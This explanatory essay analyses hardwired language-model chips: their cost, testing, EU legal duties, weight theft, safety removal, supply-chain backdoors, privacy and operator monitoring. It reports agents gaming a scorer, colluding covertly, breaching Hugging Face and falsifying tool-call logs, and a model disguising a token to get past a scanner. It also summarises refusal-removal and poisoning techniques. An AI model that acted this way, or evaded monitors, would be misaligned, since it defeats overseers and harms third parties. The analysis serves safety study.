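A model can also remain useful for years after better ones appear. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, compares language models with airliners, which got faster until the 1960s and then stayed at about the speed of the Boeing 747 because supersonic flight wasn't worth its cost and noise. He suspects that models are reaching a similar point for many tasks. In one example, Fable 5 built an elaborate testing system to make a two-line fix to a small display fault, and Raffel thinks a weaker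 model with suitable tools would have done better.

Raffel also cites reports that recent open-weight models can be useful coding agents on modest consumer hardware and approach the abilities of the best closed models from late 2025. If he is right, a manufacturer could build such a model into a chip and sell it for much longer than seven weeks. But his essay is tentative and concerns models in general, so it doesn't show that Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, was good enough for what buyers would want it to do.

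Part of Raffel's argument also favours loaded models. He cites Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of $2^{36/8}$, or about 23, over three years. Under a common rule of thumb, the number of weights a model needs grows with the square root of its training computation, so that number would fall by a factor of nearly five.

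A new model with about 1.7 billion weights could then do the work of a three-year-old model with eight billion. At 4 bits per weight, a current phone could run the new model at up to 100 tokens a second, compared with 21 for the older one. The hardwired chip would still be faster, but its speed advantage would matter less to its owner. This calculation assumes that a past trend continues and could be wrong by a large margin.

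The length of a chip's useful life largely decides whether it saves money. For the hypothetical 5,000-dollar hardwired card, busy half the time, the cost over $m$ months without electricity is

$$c \approx \frac{22.4}{m}\ \text{cents per million tokens}$$

A well-used H200 came to 3.6 cents in the same example, so the hardwired card has to stay in use for a little over six months to match that cost. Buyers who want each new frontier model as soon as it appears will rarely keep the card in use that long, but buyers who find last year's model good enough for their work easily will.

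Programmable chips also age, though less abruptly. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at one to three years, because they wear out and better chips replace them, but companies depreciate them over five or six years. The investor Michael Burry criticized this practice in late 2025, estimating that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025).

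The analysts at Alpine Macro consider these fears exaggerated. In a note reported by Fortune, they point out that new software can also speed up older chips such as Nvidia's five-year-old A100. According to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, the industry argues that GPUs can also be reused as they age, first for training models, then for serving them to customers and finally for general scientific computing. The paper calls this argument sound in principle.

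A hardwired chip can't move to easier work in this way. Improved software around it may help, but any second owner has to want the same model. Makers of consumer devices may even find this attractive, because an outdated model gives customers a reason to buy a new device every year, as *AI baked into silicon* suggests. Customers pay for the new devices, and someone has to dispose of the old ones.

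### Testing before manufacture

*AI baked into silicon* concludes that developers must test a model thoroughly before it goes into millions of chips, but concedes that current tests are far from comprehensive. Fable 5 shows how little even extensive testing can guarantee. Anthropic reports that its own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards before launch. A report of a bypass still reached the government within three days of release.

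Simple statistics also limit what tests can establish. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its true failure rate is below about

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100,000 tests without a failure, a model's failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. If a million devices each answered 100 questions a day, that would mean up to 3,000 failures daily. This estimate also assumes that the test questions resemble those of real users. People who deliberately look for weaknesses will find them more often.

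Testers have to test the quantized version of the model, because rounding the weights can change how it behaves. Near the end of training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, which can involve very small changes to the weights. Suppose the chip can store only 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and safety training moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both values round to 0.5, so quantization erases the change. If this happens to enough of the model's billions of weights, the model could refuse less reliably while keeping its general abilities almost intact.

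*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports a case of this effect in models that developers had trained to forget particular material while keeping their other abilities. The models retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83 per cent after quantization to 4 bits. Refusing is different from forgetting, but developers teach both by adjusting a finished model, so quantization may also weaken refusals.

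Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested refusals more directly in *Increased LLM Vulnerabilities from Fine-tuning and Quantization*. They used a program that keeps rewriting a harmful request until the model complies, and it succeeded more easily against quantized models than against the originals. A filter outside the model reduced the number of successful attacks, which is encouraging for hardwired chips because they can have one too.

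Other results suggest that the number of bits matters a great deal. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) tested three language models with five compression methods on measures including toxicity, privacy and fairness. Models with 4-bit weights behaved about as well as the originals, and moderate quantization improved some results. At 3 bits, the models behaved significantly worse. The HC1 combines 3-bit and 6-bit weights, so it may be in the range where behaviour starts to worsen, although the 6-bit weights could protect the most sensitive parts of the model. Bajic gives no results for refusals.

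An attacker could also exploit the difference between a model's full-precision and quantized versions. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira and colleagues produced models that behaved normally at full precision and harmfully after quantization. They first trained a model to misbehave, then retrained it to behave well while keeping every weight within the range that would round to the same value as before. A manufacturer that downloaded such a model and tested it only before quantizing it would build the harmful version into its chips.

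Before making the chip, a manufacturer can test the quantized weights by loading them into a GPU, along with the system prompt, filter and adapter it intends to ship. Generating 100,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take an H200 about 50 minutes at its theoretical limit, serving 100 users at once. The order in which a chip adds numbers can slightly change the results, so the manufacturer should repeat the tests on the first finished chips before full production.

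A longer trial would probably find more problems. The manufacturer could offer the quantized model as a cloud service for several months, watch how people break it, correct the weights and only then order the chips. But every month of this uses up part of the model's useful life. If the model remains useful for $M$ months after release, with $t$ months of testing and two months of manufacture, the hypothetical card's cost becomes

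$$c \approx \frac{22.4}{M - t - 2}\ \text{cents per million tokens}$$

If a model stays useful for a year, the cost would be 2.2 cents without a trial and 3.2 cents with a three-month trial. A trial of nearly four months would make the card as expensive as the GPU. Manufacturers who want a long trial therefore need a model that stays useful for well over a year.

### European duties to update, log and recall

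Two European Union laws require manufacturers to deal with problems they discover after a sale. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that can connect to a network or another device. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting within 24 hours of learning about it. From 11 December 2027, they must also fix vulnerabilities in newly sold products without delay and provide free security updates. This duty lasts at least five years, or less if people are unlikely to use the product for that long.

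Under the Act, manufacturers must, where applicable, ensure that security updates can address vulnerabilities. The maker of a hardwired speaker could argue that it meets this requirement by updating the filter, prompt and adapter, much as phone makers update the software around a boot ROM. Regulators might well accept this argument for a flaw that a filter reliably blocks. If nothing around the weights can contain a flaw in them, the manufacturer would have to withdraw or recall the speakers. Five years is also a long time to keep blocking new jailbreaks of a model that its developers may have stopped working on after one.

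The Cyber Resilience Act applies only to weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, such as a smart speaker's tendency to obey a hidden instruction on a web page and unlock the front door. The Act probably would not cover bad medical advice, but the EU's general product safety rules, which have applied since December 2024, can still require a recall if a consumer product is dangerous.

The EU AI Act adds stricter duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or grade exams. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for most of these uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need a safety assessment by an outside body, including many medical devices. The Act originally set earlier dates, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed them.

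High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A hardwired model can't record events by itself, but the rewritable electronics around it can. Someone who uses 100,000 tokens a day produces about 400 kilobytes of text, so a complete six-month record would need only about 73 megabytes. If the logs stay on the user's device, however, the provider may never see them.

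The Act's monitoring duty is harder to meet for offline devices. Providers must systematically collect and analyse information about how a high-risk system performs throughout its life. A cloud operator can get this information from its own servers. The maker of an offline medical monitor would have to obtain logs from hospitals, ask patients to return them or inspect devices during maintenance. The same applies to an offline device whose model is loaded into memory rather than built into the chip.

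Fixed weights are a bigger problem when the provider has to correct a fault. If a high-risk system no longer meets the requirements, the provider must immediately bring it into compliance, withdraw it from sale, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. When an authority orders corrective action, the provider has at most 15 working days. A two-month respin would miss that deadline, so the provider would need a filter or adapter that corrects the fault, or would have to take the devices out of use until new chips were ready.

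| Duty | Applies from | What a hardwired product needs |
|---|---|---|
| Report exploited vulnerabilities | 11 September 2026 | A way for users and researchers to report them |
| Fix vulnerabilities through security updates | 11 December 2027 | Updatable software around the model, and a recall plan |
| Keep logs, for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Rewritable storage |
| Monitor performance after sale, for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | A way to obtain data from the device |
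| Correct, disable or recall faulty systems, for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | An effective filter or adapter, a means of disabling the device, or physical return |

A hardwired model in a data centre could meet all these duties if its operator kept spare GPU capacity or was willing to suspend the service. A connected device could meet most of them. A sealed toy with a built-in model and no data connection would be the hardest product to correct, and its lack of a connection would probably put it outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

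## Theft, tampering and privacy

Once a maker has sold a chip, the buyer can open it, measure it and change whatever is connected to it. Some buyers may want to copy the weights or change how the model behaves, while others simply want to keep their conversations private. Luo, Master and Kindler (2025), in *Private LLM technology*, name both the model's parameters and the data it processes among the things that need protection. The main risks depend on the arrangement:

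| | Cloud service | Loaded model on a device | Hardwired chip on a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Intruders and dishonest staff | Anyone who can copy the file | The chip factory, or a holder with a laboratory |
| **Behaviour** | Jailbreaks by users | Retraining by the holder | Jailbreaks and altered adapters |
| **User's data** | The operator receives every prompt | Other software on the device | Other software on the device |

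A hardwired chip in a data centre has the same privacy risks as any other cloud service, but an intruder cannot copy the weights from the chip over the network.

### Copying the weights

A cloud operator keeps a model's weights as a file on its servers. A thief who gets in could copy the 16 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 8B in about two minutes at one gigabit a second. Customers can also learn something about the weights from the model's answers alone. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models through the company's paid interface for less than 20 dollars.

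A more common method is distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one. A cloud operator can limit how many questions each customer asks, but it cannot do this for a chip the customer has. A chip as fast as the HC1 could generate about 1.5 billion tokens of training data a day.

The weights of a loaded model are stored on the device. The maker can encrypt the file, but the processor has to decrypt the weights to use them, and someone who has the device and controls its software can often find them in memory. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) estimates that a programmer of average skill can copy unprotected weights from a GPU in less than an hour.

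Li proposes a hardwired chip partly to make theft harder, since the chip has no file to copy. But the developer still has the original file, and a company that orders hardwired chips from TSMC has to trust it with a complete quantized copy of the model, because the layout data for the masks includes the weights. Making GPUs never requires giving the factory the models they will run.

The holder of a finished chip can try to read the weights from the metal by removing the chip's layers one at a time, photographing them under a microscope and using software to turn the pictures into bits. This process destroys the chip. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) notes that video-game enthusiasts already read mask ROM this way to preserve old games. *A Tool for Reverse Engineering Mask ROM Firmware* (Goodspeed, 2023) presents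 an open tool for extracting tens of thousands of bits from such photographs.

Researchers have also read mask ROM in a desktop processor. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) describes how a team used polishing, plasma etching and an electron microscope on an AMD Sempron from the 130-nanometre generation. They found three 30-kilobyte blocks of ROM, which together hold 720,000 bits. A language model with eight billion weights averaging 4 bits each needs 32 billion bits, about 44,000 times as many.

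### Is it practical to read billions of weights?

Photographing that many bits would take days. Each weight on the HC1 takes up about as much area as a square 320 nanometres across. If 100 pixels were enough to read one weight, imaging a layer would take 800 billion pixels. A microscope that recorded 10 million pixels a second would finish in 22 hours, or in about nine days with finer pixels of 10 nanometres. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) gives a similar range, from several hours to tens of days, for scanning a full chip with a laser microscope.

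Preparing the chip is harder. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and found that most work on finished chips concerned the 180- to 28-nanometre generations. Only four publications covered the transistor type introduced at 22 nanometres, which the HC1's 6-nanometre process also uses. The equipment costs millions of dollars. Dust or uneven polishing can ruin a layer, so a perfect reading requires several copies of the chip. People also still have to correct the software's mistakes.

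Published research probably understates what governments and specialised companies can do. Karadağ and colleagues note that the work's cost limits its practical use mostly to national security and supply-chain checks, and that academic research lags behind industry.

A hardwired model may also be easier to read than other circuits of the same generation. HNLPU stores its weights in coarse upper wiring, and the HC1 probably does too. A thief would reach these layers first and could read the weights without resolving the finest patterns below, although someone would still have to study those patterns once to understand the circuit.

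The copy doesn't have to be perfect either, because a language model can tolerate many small errors, whereas one wrong bit makes an encryption key useless. If the software misread one bit in 10,000, the copy would contain 3.2 million wrong bits and might still work well. The thief could then compare the copy's answers with those of an intact chip and repair some of the damage by training the copy further.

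Li estimates that reading the weights from a 28-nanometre hardwired chip would cost over 50,000 dollars and take three to six months. Nobody has tested this estimate, and the cost looks too low because Li prices laboratory rental at 5,000 to 10,000 dollars a day, so 50,000 dollars would pay for ten days at most. But even several million dollars would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so a government or large company could plausibly read a chip, though an ordinary owner could not. If the model were spread over 50 chips, the thief would have to repeat the work for each one. Once a thief succeeded, however, the weights would be a file that anyone could copy.

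Some designs might let someone recover the weights without a microscope. In Li's proposal, a separate computer handles attention, so the chip has to send it intermediate results from every layer. Part of each layer calculates $y = Wx$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights. Someone who can choose the input $x$ and see the output $y$ can calculate $W$ with ordinary algebra after as many independent inputs as $W$ has columns, which is 4,096 in Li's larger example. The owner controls the input to at least the first layer, so some of its weights would be exposed. Li's security analysis doesn't discuss this. Keeping intermediate results on the chip, as the HC1 seems to do, avoids the problem.

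### Listening to the chip

An attacker can also measure a chip while it runs, without destroying it. A circuit's power use depends slightly on the numbers it processes. The attacker records the power use or electromagnetic emissions for many known inputs, predicts how the signal would vary for each possible value of a weight, and keeps the value whose prediction best matches the recordings.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights this way from the matrix units of an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. They held a probe over the chip while it ran a two-layer image-recognition network, which is tiny compared with a language model.

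*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) simulated attacks on larger image-recognition networks to see how the difficulty grows. The simulated attacker had perfect measurements, and the paper counted the recordings needed to make a copy about as accurate as the original. An eight-layer network took 5,000 recordings and an 11-layer one took 20,000. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 were not enough. Recovering a standard encryption key in the same setting took fewer than ten. With realistic noise, recovering even the first layer of a network took more than ten million.

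They found two reasons for this. Each layer of a network discards some of the variation in its input, so an attacker has less variation to analyze in deeper layers. Networks also usually use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds off small contributions to a large sum, so several possible weights can produce the same result. Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from a small device.

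These results may not apply directly to a hardwired chip. A 4-bit weight has 16 possible values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit weight, so an attacker has far fewer to distinguish. Li also concedes that fixed weights produce a repeatable power signature. However, a hardwired chip uses many weights at once, so their signals overlap.

A thief has no reason to steal the HC1's weights, because anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B in a more precise form than the chip contains. The valuable part of such a product might be an adapter trained by a company on its own data. Horvath and colleagues point out that if the base model is public, a thief needs only the adapter. For Llama 3.1 8B, that could mean copying 42 million numbers instead of eight billion. An adapter in the chip's SRAM is lost when the power goes off, so the device must also keep a copy as an ordinary file in storage.

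### Removing the refusals

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did this on one GPU for less than 200 dollars. The model's refusal rate fell to about 1 per cent on two tests, and it kept its general abilities. Volkov's *Badllama 3* (2024) reports that removing the safety training from Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of the HC1's model, took one minute on a single GPU. Customers of a cloud service can try something similar only if the operator lets them train their own versions.

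Fixed weights may not prevent someone from removing a model's safety training if the chip also has memory for an adapter. Lermen and colleagues removed safety training by training an adapter on top of a quantized model, leaving the original weights unchanged. A hardwired chip with adapter memory has the same two parts, a fixed model and a trainable adapter.

The adapter may not even need to be large. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models. They found that refusal depended largely on one direction, or pattern, in the lists of numbers that pass between layers. If the vector $r$ has length 1 and points in that direction, removing it from a layer's output changes the weight table from $W$ to

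$$W - r\,r^{\top}W \;=\; W + BA, \qquad B = -r,\quad A = r^{\top}W$$

This is an adapter only one number wide. In Llama 3.1 8B, it would affect two tables in each of the 32 layers and contain about 850,000 numbers. At 16 bits each, they would take up 1.7 megabytes, a fiftieth of the size of the 84-megabyte adapter described earlier. A chip with enough memory for useful adapters would probably have room for this one. The HC1's coarse weights might make the change less precise, and no one has published a test on that chip.

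*AI baked into silicon* argues that hacking the adapter memory would be harder than retraining an open-weight model, but predicts that any working method would spread. It probably would, because an adapter is a small file that people can share. But an HC1 customer might not need to hack anything, because Taalas offers adapter support as a feature. Guan and colleagues want TOM's adapters to correct errors in the base model after manufacture, but an adapter that can correct behaviour throughout the model can also make it worse.

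A chip without adapter memory would prevent this attack because the holder could not retrain the model. But the holder would still control the software around the model, which offers other ways to get past its refusals. That software supplies the system prompt and picks each token from the model's scores, so it can also write the first words of an answer for the model to continue. Models often continue an answer they would have refused to start.

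The consequences depend on what the model can do. *AI baked into silicon* describes small models as unlikely to help much with a dangerous pathogen, but raises disinformation as a concern. Someone could buy a few thousand cheap devices, remove their safeguards and use them as a portable data centre for writing propaganda.

### Signed adapters

The obvious defence is to let the chip load only adapters its maker has approved. The maker signs each adapter with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with a public key stored in its ROM. The public key doesn't have to be secret, so an attacker who reads the ROM cannot forge a signature.

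The hardwired chip has to do the check itself, because the holder can alter software on the computer next to it. The chip also has to prevent anyone from changing the adapter after the check, including through the test connections that engineers use during manufacture. It needs a counter that only goes up, or an attacker could reload an old adapter with a valid signature and a known flaw.

Even a correctly designed check can fail under physical attack. *Security through Transparency* describes five attacks on the RP2350, a small Raspberry Pi processor with protection against induced faults. Researchers disturbed the chip with voltage changes, electromagnetic pulses and lasers, which let them bypass signature checks and run unapproved software. Each attack requires physical access to the chip, which the owner of a user-held device has.

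If the maker also wants to keep its adapters secret, it has to encrypt them and put a secret key in each chip. Zonenberg and colleagues read bits from the RP2350's antifuses, a kind of memory that manufacturers had promoted as especially secure. After studying blank chips, they needed one target chip, a day of preparation and a few hours on an ion-beam microscope. The basic attack showed neighbouring rows as combined pairs, so it did not separate every bit, but they identified several ways that might.

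Signing also requires an organisation that can test adapters and protect the private key for as long as the chips are in use. If the key leaks, anyone can sign an adapter, and the maker cannot replace a public key that is fixed in ROM. Wang and colleagues designed ROMA so that many applications could each have an adapter, but signing would take some of that freedom from customers because every developer would need the maker's approval. A signature shows who approved an adapter and that nobody has changed it since, but the adapter could still be unsafe.

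### Faults in memory

Attackers can sometimes change weights without permission to write to them. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main memory in phones and GPUs, stores each bit as a small electric charge. In an attack called Rowhammer, the attacker reads one row repeatedly in quick succession, which can disturb the charge in a neighbouring row and flip some of its bits.

*GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the effect on an Nvidia A6000 GPU, where a single flipped bit could reduce an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80 per cent to less than 1 per cent. An attacker could flip the bit from another program that shared the GPU. Error-correcting memory can repair single flipped bits, but it somewhat reduces speed and capacity.

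Attackers could also use bit flips to remove refusals. In *PrisonBreak* (2024), Coalson and colleagues found that changing 25 or fewer carefully chosen bits was enough to jailbreak language models with billions of weights. Llama 3.1 8B has about 128 billion bits in its 16-bit form, and an attacker would have to flip exactly the right ones, which is much harder than causing random damage.

Mask ROM resists these attacks because each bit is a fixed connection with no charge to disturb. Other parts of a hardwired system can still be vulnerable, such as the external DRAM where HNLPU keeps its embedding tables and long conversations. The HC1 keeps its adapters and KV cache in SRAM, which isn't subject to Rowhammer, although someone with physical access could try to disturb it with voltage changes or a laser. A restart would usually clear such a fault if the device had a clean copy of the adapter.

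### Flaws from the supply chain

ROM preserves harmful weights as reliably as harmless ones. A model that otherwise seems normal can have a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes it misbehave. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues used 250 training documents to plant such a trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, a range that includes the HC1's model. Their trigger only made the models write gibberish, so it is uncertain whether more dangerous behaviour would be as easy to plant.

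Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger phrase. If someone discovers it later, the maker of a hardwired chip can only try to block it from outside the chip.

Tampering can also happen at the factory. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) considers an attacker who adds a hidden circuit to only some of the chips in a batch. A buyer who destroys a few chips to inspect them could easily miss the altered ones. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) examines changes that replace one logic gate with another that looks almost the same under an electron microscope. According to the paper, more expensive imaging and other tests might still reveal these changes.

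Altered weights would be easier to detect than a hidden circuit. Suppose the chip has a test mode that returns $Wx$ for a chosen $x$, and the maker compares the result with the correct one. If the factory has changed any number in $W$, a random list of zeros and ones will reveal the change with a probability of at least one half. After 20 such lists, the chance of missing it is at most

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx \text{one in a million}$$

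This assumes exact arithmetic and a test mode that the attacker has not tampered with. The test is quick, so the maker could check every chip. But the same test mode would let a thief calculate the weights, as in Li's design. This doesn't matter for an open-weight model, so its maker could leave the test mode on and let buyers check their own chips. The maker of a secret model would have to disable the test mode permanently after testing.

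### Keeping conversations private

The operator of an ordinary cloud service can read every prompt, and a court can order it to keep prompts it has promised to delete. In May 2025, a US court hearing a lawsuit brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order to keep new conversations ended that September.

Encryption hides the text of a conversation from others on the network, but Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) showed that an eavesdropper could often identify the topic from the size and timing of the encrypted data packets. A very fast chip could reduce this leak because the operator could send the whole answer at once instead of a few words at a time, though the length of the answer would still be visible.

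A model on the user's device, whether loaded or hardwired, can answer without sending anything over the network. Both Wang and colleagues and Guan and colleagues list privacy among the benefits of running models locally. Running a model this way also prevents its maker from seeing misuse.

Some cloud services are designed to offer similar privacy. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for the model on an iPhone. Before sending a request, the phone obtains an attestation, a signed statement from the server's chip that proves which chip it is and what software it is running. If that software is on a public list, the phone encrypts the request so that only the approved servers can read it.

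Apple designed the servers to delete the data after answering each request and left out the tools its staff would normally use to log in remotely. An outside company relays the requests, which hides the phone's network address from Apple. Apple also publishes the server software so researchers can check whether it does what Apple says it does.

Users still have to trust Apple's chips, its signing keys and the software on their own phones. Attestation has failed on other companies' systems. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes a device, built for less than 1,000 dollars, that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. On an Intel system, the researchers used it to extract an attestation key and forge the signed statements. On an AMD system, they recovered other secret keys from software running in a protected virtual machine. The attack requires physical access to the server, so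 the operator or a dishonest employee could carry it out. The researchers did not attack Apple's system.

A private cloud could also run on hardwired chips. Their fixed weights would make it easier to prove which model answered, but attestation would still have to cover the adapter and the host computer, which handles the decrypted text.

Local processing means a conversation doesn't have to be sent over a network, but the app that displays it can still save it or send it elsewhere. Any web search by the assistant also reveals at least the search terms. Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature announced in 2024, was designed to take screenshots regularly and save them on the user's computer. Microsoft postponed it after security researchers found that an early version stored text from the screenshots in an unencrypted database. That database would have included any chat with a local model that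 appeared on the screen.

Backups can copy a private conversation to the cloud after the model has finished running. They can also copy an adapter that was trained on the user's messages and may have memorised some of them. If the device is a high-risk system under European law, the logs it keeps may also contain private conversations.

The chip itself can leak information to someone nearby. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that uses electromagnetic emissions from small devices to target prompts and answers. It focuses on the last step for each token, in which the model scores its vocabulary. Horvath and colleagues detected emissions from a desktop GPU running a language model 100 centimetres away and through glass, but they call this part of their work exploratory. An attacker would need special equipment close to the device, so for most owners an unencrypted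 backup is a much greater risk.

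## Monitoring by an operator who runs the chips

A company that runs a model in its own data centre receives every prompt and answer. Its customers lose some privacy, but the company can look for misuse and for misbehaviour by the model itself. These checks matter more now that companies connect models to tools such as web browsers and programs that run code, because a model with tools can do damage without a person acting on its advice.

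### From account to suspension

The operator knows which account sent each request and can treat accounts differently. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, only approved partners can use the company's Mythos models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a milder approach for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, and the monitors look at more context for these accounts.

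Classifiers then screen the prompt. OpenAI uses them to stop dangerous hacking requests before they reach the model. Anthropic applies its real-time classifiers to all traffic, including that from customers whose conversations it has agreed not to store.

The operator can read a reasoning model's chain of thought, the text of its intermediate steps, while the model works. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that checking this text can be far more effective than checking only actions and answers. In Astra's public service, classifiers check both the reasoning and the actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. ChatGPT may then ask the user to review the action, but a task sent through the programming interface stops.

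The operator can also read the model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. The simplest detector is a linear probe, which computes

$$s = w \cdot x$$

where $x$ is the list of numbers at one layer and $w$ is a list of the same length, trained on examples so that $s$ is high when the model is processing something dangerous. In Llama 3.1 8B, this takes 4,096 multiplications, compared with about eight billion to produce the token.

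According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company runs activation classifiers on every token the model generates. The classifiers pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine reasoning, tool use and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

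The investigators look at whole sequences because a harmful plan can consist of harmless-looking steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which a scanner blocked a model from using an access token, a kind of password for software. The model split the token into two fragments, disguised them and put them back together when the program ran, so the scanner never detected the complete token. The model's reasoning explicitly described this as a way to get past the scanner.

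Some misuse is visible only across many conversations, so operators also keep logs. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days by default. Staff can read them only in limited circumstances, for example after an automated system has flagged them, and a tamper-proof record shows who has read them. If an investigation confirms misuse, the operator can suspend the account.

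### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after a serious failure in July 2026. It was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must break into a program through a given vulnerability. No model has ever solved 198 of these tasks, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and some of the 198 are probably impossible. Many of the agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but they shared a store of software packages and found they could leave each other messages there. About 1,200 agents did this, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

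OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team saw models reaching the internet from a test environment in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June. Neither warning stopped the testing. Better detection would not have helped if nobody had acted on it, regardless of which chips the models ran on.

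OpenAI now aims to monitor the reasoning of every model connected to tools anywhere in the company. By August it required this monitoring whenever its most capable models were trained or tested with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) extends the monitoring to all customers' use of Astra with tools, which the company says takes a significant amount of computing power. OpenAI estimates that the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate already knowing what to look for.

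The logs made an outside investigation possible. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 agent transcripts with full chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. The investigators matched messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, which let them follow an idea from one agent to the next. They found that a single agent had coordinated much of the early work and that others had risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

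The chains of thought also showed that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. A record of network traffic would instead have suggested that they wanted to steal the test answers.

The investigators estimate, however, that they had only a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some tool calls, so that the log showed one command while the computer ran another. The cases METR found were small tests, but more skilful falsifications could have escaped notice. An operator therefore needs to record actions somewhere the model cannot reach.

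Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so people could not have read all this material in six days. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search it. Sol made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It was also one of the models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

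### The same service on hardwired chips

If the operator replaced its GPUs with HC1 cards, the account checks, text screening and logs would keep working, because the cards sit in an ordinary server that receives the prompt before the chip does and handles the answer afterwards. One HC1 running constantly would produce about 5.9 gigabytes of text a day, so 30 days of answers would fit on an ordinary disk.

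Chain-of-thought monitoring would also still work, because the chip outputs reasoning like any other text, but it depends on the model writing its reasoning down. In a Fortune article about Astra's design, Kahn (2026) describes looped transformers, which pass a token through the same block of layers several times. Each pass does some of the reasoning, but none of it becomes readable text. OpenAI reportedly uses the method in part of Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the company had limited its use of the method to keep the reasoning readable.

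Looped models would suit hardwired chips well because they get more performance from a given number of weights, and the number of weights determines how much silicon a hardwired model needs. Manufacturers would therefore have a reason to choose looped models, even though their reasoning is the hardest to monitor. No one has announced a hardwired chip that runs a looped model.

Activations are the one thing an operator might be unable to monitor on a hardwired chip. On a GPU, they pass through memory that the operator's software controls, so an engineer can copy them by adding a line of code. On a hardwired chip, they travel along fixed wires, and the operator can read them only if the designers provided a way to do so. The Next Platform's description of the HC1 covers the SRAM for the KV cache and adapters but mentions no way to read activations, and Taalas keeps the details of how the chip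 works secret. It is therefore unknown whether an HC1 operator can read them.

Getting the activations off the chip would be easy. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations at each layer boundary for each token, or 8 kilobytes at 16 bits each. At 17,000 tokens a second, one layer would produce 139 megabytes a second and all 32 would produce about 4.5 gigabytes, well within the capacity of a full-width PCI Express slot. But the designers would have to include the necessary circuits before manufacture.

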